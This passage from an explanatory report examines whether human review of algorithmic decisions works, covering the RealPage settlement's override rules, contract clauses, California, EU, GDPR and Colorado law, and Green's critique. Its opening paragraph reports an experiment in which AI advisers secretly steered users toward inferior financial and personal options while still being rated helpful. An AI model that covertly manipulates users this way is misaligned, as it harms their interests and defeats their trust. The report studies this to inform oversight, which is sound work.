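Another experiment did include worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes work by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about money or personal problems. Two of the advisers secretly aimed to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people preferred it about five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A product that misleads its users could therefore score almost as well on a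 vendor's satisfaction survey as one that doesn't.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) separately measures what people thought of the AI, whether they recognised its influence, and how far their decisions changed. An auditor who interviews reviewers can similarly compare their answers with their results on seeded errors.

Interviews can still suggest what to test next. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), seven of the 158 participants who left comments wrote that the AI's advice made them think harder about the patient. One "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". No log would have recorded that feeling, but a deployer could test whether it improves decisions by withholding the advice on a random set of cases.

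## Require a real review in contracts and law

A deployer that finds its review is weak can change its own staffing and targets, but it usually needs the vendor's cooperation to change the screen. It can require that cooperation in the contract before it buys, and in some places the law already imposes similar duties. The federal settlement with RealPage is a useful model for both contracts and laws because it turns complaints about auto-accept and overrides into specific prohibitions.

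### What the RealPage judgment prohibits

A judge approved the settlement as a court judgment in May 2026. The terms below come from the text the U.S. Department of Justice filed in November 2025. Much of that text restricts RealPage's use of data from competing landlords, but Section V covers how landlords accept or refuse recommended rents.

Paragraph V.A.1 allows an auto-accept feature only if it requires users to set its limits individually. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement to the court, says in its summary that landlords must set the limits themselves, but later says only that they must be able to configure the feature. The looser reading would change almost nothing, since landlords could already adjust RealPage's defaults. The judgment's wording supports the stricter reading, but it doesn't settle whether a landlord who confirms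 a pre-filled 3% has "set" it. Landlords can also choose limits so wide that auto-accept approves everything.

Paragraph V.A.2 covers the "governor guardrail", which limits how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's. The limit must be the same percentage in both directions, and the user must be able to choose it. Suppose instead that the limits were 5% a day upwards and 2% downwards, and the right rent fell from $2,000 to $1,600. The recommendation would take 12 days to come down but only five to climb back. With 5% both ways, it would take five days in each direction.

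Paragraph V.B fixes a similar imbalance. According to the complaint, the software used competitors' data to calculate a price floor and a price ceiling, and its recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. The software must now give users the option to let recommendations go as far below the floor as they can go above the ceiling.

The broadest term, V.A.5, bars RealPage from offering a product that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a user's ability to reject or override a recommendation. That covers making overrides harder as well as banning them outright. But landlords may still use the software to record why their staff refused recommendations, so a property manager could face the same form as before if the landlord wants it.

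V.C bars RealPage from requiring customers to accept recommended rents, rewarding them for accepting, or rewarding its own staff for getting them to accept. RealPage can still pay advisors a bonus when clients renew their contracts, which may encourage similar behaviour. Advisors with no bonus at stake can also still argue for a recommendation. If an advisor phones a property manager's boss about a refusal, RealPage might say that the call is not a product feature and involves no incentive, though the judgment defines its products to include services.

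### How the judgment is enforced

A monitor chosen by the government will check RealPage's compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The monitor can interview employees and inspect the software's code, and RealPage can't retaliate against anyone who gives the monitor information. RealPage's antitrust compliance officer must also regularly audit the software features covered by V.A and V.B.

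Those audits don't have to cover the ban on incentives in V.C. The judgment relies instead on the monitor and on an annual certification by RealPage's general counsel, under penalty of perjury. This is a weak spot, because outsiders can't see a bonus plan as easily as they can see a button in the software.

The monitor's reports go to the government and, with few exceptions, stay confidential, so a landlord considering the software can't use them to learn whether refusing a recommendation has become easier. The judgment lasts seven years, and the government can end it after four.

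When RealPage settled, it said it had already made or planned these changes, so the judgment may mainly prevent it from reversing them.

### The American Antitrust Institute's criticism

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for competition, argued that making refusal easier may not stop the software from raising rents. A landlord can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. In the institute's example, RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20% increase to every customer in a market. Each landlord knows that its competitors have probably received similar advice, so it feels safe raising rents by 10%.

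On a $2,000 apartment, the recommended rent would be $2,400 and the final rent $2,200. The log would record a refusal, and nobody would have impeded that refusal, but the tenant would still pay $200 more a month. The institute therefore considers the gap between recommended and final prices more informative than the acceptance rate, and objects that the settlement leaves it out. However, the gap, like the acceptance rate, means little without a baseline.

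The institute also points out that landlords may want to accept RealPage's recommendations. If higher rents across the market benefit them all, they don't need the company to pressure them. A right to refuse protects a reviewer who disagrees with a recommendation, but it doesn't help a tenant when the reviewer wants the higher rent that the software recommends.

The Justice Department defended its settlement with RealPage in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), which covers eight comments. Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026) reports that the department told the court the settlement fully resolves the problem. In its earlier impact statement, the department reasoned that RealPage can no longer use competitors' confidential data to generate a recommendation, apart from limited exceptions, and that a settlement avoids the cost and uncertainty of a trial.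 This reasonably answers the charge that landlords were sharing information. It is less convincing on influence over pricing, since a recommendation based on public data can also pull a manager's price upwards.

### Turning the terms into contract requirements

The institute also gives a warning that applies to any contract. In a 2010 settlement, Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, agreed not to threaten to withhold concerts from venues that chose another ticket seller. Ten years later, the government went back to court to clarify and strengthen terms it had considered clear. Live Nation argued that telling a venue it might get fewer shows wasn't a threat.

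A ban on "pressure" or "unreasonable friction" invites the same argument. The requirements below instead describe things a buyer can observe.

| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Auto-accept stays off until the deployer types its own limits into blank fields. | Open a new account and look for pre-filled values. Repeat after each update. |
| Limits on how far a recommendation can move are the same size in both directions, and the deployer chooses them. | Enter test data that justify a large rise, then an equally large fall, and compare the recommendations. |
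| Refusing takes no more steps or time than accepting, except for steps the deployer has requested in writing. | Time 20 acceptances and 20 refusals, from opening the case until the decision takes effect. |
| The vendor earns the same fee whatever the reviewer decides, and offers no discount or other benefit for acceptances. | Compare the invoices with the log of decisions, and read any customer reward scheme. |
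| No vendor employee's pay or appraisal depends on acceptance rates or the use of auto-accept. | Inspect bonus plans and sales targets, and interview some of the advisors. |
| Vendor staff contact a reviewer's manager about a refusal only if the deployer has asked them to. | Compare the vendor's call and email records with the list of refusals. |
| The log records the recommendation, the value before it, the final decision, how long the case was open, and whether a person or a setting accepted it. | Pick 50 entries and try to reconstruct each decision. |
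| The deployer may plant known errors and vary the screen for a random share of cases. | Run a test before making the final payment. |

The fee requirement's ban on discounts and other benefits follows paragraph V.C of the RealPage judgment. This requirement does the most to remove the vendor's motive to weaken human review, but it's also likely to be the hardest to negotiate, because a vendor that earns a share of savings would need a new business model. A buyer that can't get it should put more effort into the requirements on friction and testing.

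A vendor can't fairly promise that reviewers will catch a particular share of errors, because the deployer decides how much time they have. But it could promise that the same reviewers, with the same workload, will catch at least as many planted errors on its screen as on a plain one where nothing is preselected and refusing a recommendation takes one click. The contract should state how many errors the test will include and how large a gap counts as a failure, since a difference of a few percentage points could be due to chance. If the vendor's screen fails, the contract could simply require the vendor to supply the plain one.

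Contracts have two limits. A small clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard terms or go without the system. And the person affected by the decision isn't a party to the contract, so if the deployer likes fast approvals as much as the vendor does, nobody will enforce the clauses on friction.

### California's ban on coercion

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, makes it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" while coercing someone to adopt the price or terms it recommends. The law applies to any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data. The data doesn't have to be confidential, so the law could cover software that the RealPage settlement allows.

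The duty falls on whoever does the coercing, which could be the vendor or a customer, but the law doesn't define coercion. A vendor that threatened to cancel a landlord's contract for refusing recommendations would clearly risk breaking it. A pre-ticked box or a ten-minute form probably isn't coercion, even though either could raise acceptance across thousands of decisions. The RealPage judgment uses a much broader phrase, "impedes in any way", but it binds only one company.

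AB 325 also has nothing to offer a patient or a job applicant, because it concerns prices and other commercial terms.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between vendor and deployer. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

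Article 14 explicitly covers the interface, so a vendor can't treat its design as the customer's responsibility. But it doesn't mention defaults, the effort it takes to reject a recommendation, or the vendor's fees. A vendor could argue that requiring a long form to reverse an output is acceptable because the reviewer can still reverse it. The better argument against the form is that oversight must be effective, and a buyer could support it with a test showing that the form makes reviewers catch fewer errors. A deployer that allows four minutes for a case that needs 20 has arguably failed to provide "support", though the Act sets no minimum time.

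Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending. A buyer should check the date in the amended Act before treating Article 14 as binding, but can put the same requirements in a contract now.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions in a few situations, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person then usually has the right to human intervention and to contest the result. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which is usually the deployer.

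The word "solely" creates an incentive to add a token reviewer. If a bank employee clicks "accept" on every refusal the software recommends, the bank can say a person made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for vendors to argue that only their customers make decisions. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it produced credit scores and the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. In this case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

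The ruling can therefore place the duty on the company that produces the score. This suits a credit agency, which is the controller of its own scores. A software vendor that only processes data on a customer's instructions may not be a controller, and the duty would then stay with the customer. The ruling also concerns how much weight the recipient gives the score, so an auditor still has to check whether reviewers ever depart from it for good reasons. Defaults, workload and staff targets are relevant evidence, but Article 22 doesn't regulate them directly.

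The UK amended its version of Article 22 in 2025, and a decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". A reviewer therefore has to contribute to the decision, not just be present, but organisations still have to work out what counts as meaningful.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has also audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools, and made almost 300 recommendations. It reported in November 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others inferred gender or ethnicity from a name. These findings mostly concern fairness and privacy, but filtering also undermines human review, because a recruiter who carefully reads every application on a shortlist can't catch a wrong rejection if the software has already removed that person. An auditor should therefore ask for a sample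 of the applications that never reached the reviewer.

### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

Colorado's new law on automated decisions applies when a system's output "materially influences" an important decision, such as whether to hire someone. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Vendors must give deployers documentation, and deployers must notify the people affected and explain unfavourable results to them, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

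The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November. They presume that a score, rank or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or while deciding. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes an example from the rules in which a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The rules still presume that the score materially influenced the decision because the manager saw it.

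The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the manager:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the expertise to carry out that review

The manager in the example could probably meet this standard if there is evidence of the review. If the manager hired the top name on the AI's list without looking at anything else, the employer couldn't rebut the presumption.

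Colorado's rule is the only one of these that addresses workload directly, through its requirement about time. An investigator could compare the number of decisions with the hours on the payroll, as with Cigna's 1.2-second denials. A recruiter who handled 300 candidates in a five-hour day would have had an average of one minute for each, including the reported interview.

An employer can also cite a decision that didn't follow the AI's output, but this evidence is less reliable because a reviewer who rejected a few recommendations at random would produce it too. A seeded-error test would be much stronger proof.

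The CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, objected to the law's low threshold, under which any more than trivial influence counts. It preferred California's privacy regulations, which apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It also wanted Colorado to exempt general-purpose AI tools when a person keeps full authority over the decision. A low threshold creates paperwork for employers whose staff barely glanced at a score. But an exemption based on authority would cover the Polish employment advisers, who could override the algorithm but almost never did.

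The attorney general's August draft had offered two versions of the rebuttal standard. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, one would make it noticeably easier for existing systems to escape the law. The details of the rebuttal standard therefore matter as much as the presumption.

If the law applies, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. A candidate who asks for a human review must get confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45. AI can't assist in that review, so the second reviewer should be less exposed to the recommendation than the first, but only candidates who ask for the review benefit from it.

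Colorado rewards employers for a real first review but doesn't require one, and an employer may spend less staff time by letting the law apply than by properly reviewing every candidate at the start. Suppose it rejects 1,000 people. Five minutes of independent review for each takes about 83 hours. If 5% of them later request a half-hour human review, those reviews take only 25 hours, plus the work of sending notices.

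As of 3 December the rules weren't yet final, according to Staney, and a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge decides a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation.

### What each rule reaches

| Rule | Who carries the duty | Defaults | Friction | Workload | Metrics and incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
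| RealPage judgment | Vendor | Yes, for auto-accept and price limits | Yes, for the vendor's product | No | Bans rewards for acceptance, but not landlords' targets for their own staff |
| AB 325 | Anyone who coerces adoption of a price | Only if coercive | Only if coercive | No | Only if coercive |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Vendor for design, deployer for staffing | Not expressly | Reviewers must be able to override | Indirectly, through "support" | Not expressly |
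| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually the deployer, sometimes the producer of a score | As evidence only | As evidence only | As evidence only | As evidence only |
| Colorado's rules | Deployer must rebut the presumption, vendor supplies documents | Not directly | Not directly | Yes, through the time available | Not directly |

None of these rules requires anyone to measure the catch rate. A deployer could satisfy all of them on paper without knowing whether its reviewers stop any errors. The RealPage judgment and Colorado's rules complement each other best, because the judgment covers the vendor's product and Colorado's rules cover the reviewer's time and evidence. But the judgment binds only RealPage, and Colorado's rules apply only in that state.

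### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and identified two problems. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them, and requiring it anyway makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting software it would otherwise have to reject by saying that a person will catch the mistakes. When the person doesn't, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility.

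The first claim is too strong if it means that reviewers never help, since the experts in *EduPanel* and the airport screeners caught many errors. But in most experiments in this field, reviewers missed a large share of errors, and no good evidence supports a policy that assumes review will succeed.

The second claim is harder to answer because Colorado's rules could produce the effect Green describes. An employer can take its software outside the law by documenting an independent review, and its rejected candidates then lose the explanation and the second review. Even if the documents are accurate, the reviewers may still miss most of the software's errors, in which case the exemption protects the employer and leaves the candidates worse off.

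Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to examine that case and approve or reject it. This puts the burden on the organisation that chose the system rather than on the employee who signs off its output. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the reviewer and keep the software.

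One reply is that human involvement has purposes besides correcting errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may also be there to treat someone with dignity, explain a decision or take responsibility for it. They want the law to specify which role the person should play. A tenant facing eviction may reasonably want to speak to someone who can listen, even if that person wouldn't improve the average decision. But that reason can't justify a reviewer who never meets the tenant and whose only job is to catch mistakes.

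An agency may already depend on a system that could take months to justify fully. During that time, a reviewer who stops only some errors is better than none, as long as the agency doesn't cite the review as a reason to keep or expand the system. Green's demand for evidence is also easier to meet once a system is running, because the deployer can measure its own reviewers instead of relying on studies of other people.

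A buyer can apply the same idea before signing a contract by asking the vendor for the catch and false-override rates of reviewers who used its screen at a realistic pace. If the vendor has never measured these rates, the buyer should run a trial first and shouldn't count the reviewer as a safeguard until it has the results. If the trial shows that reviewers catch few errors, the buyer has to decide whether the software is accurate enough to use without a reviewer.
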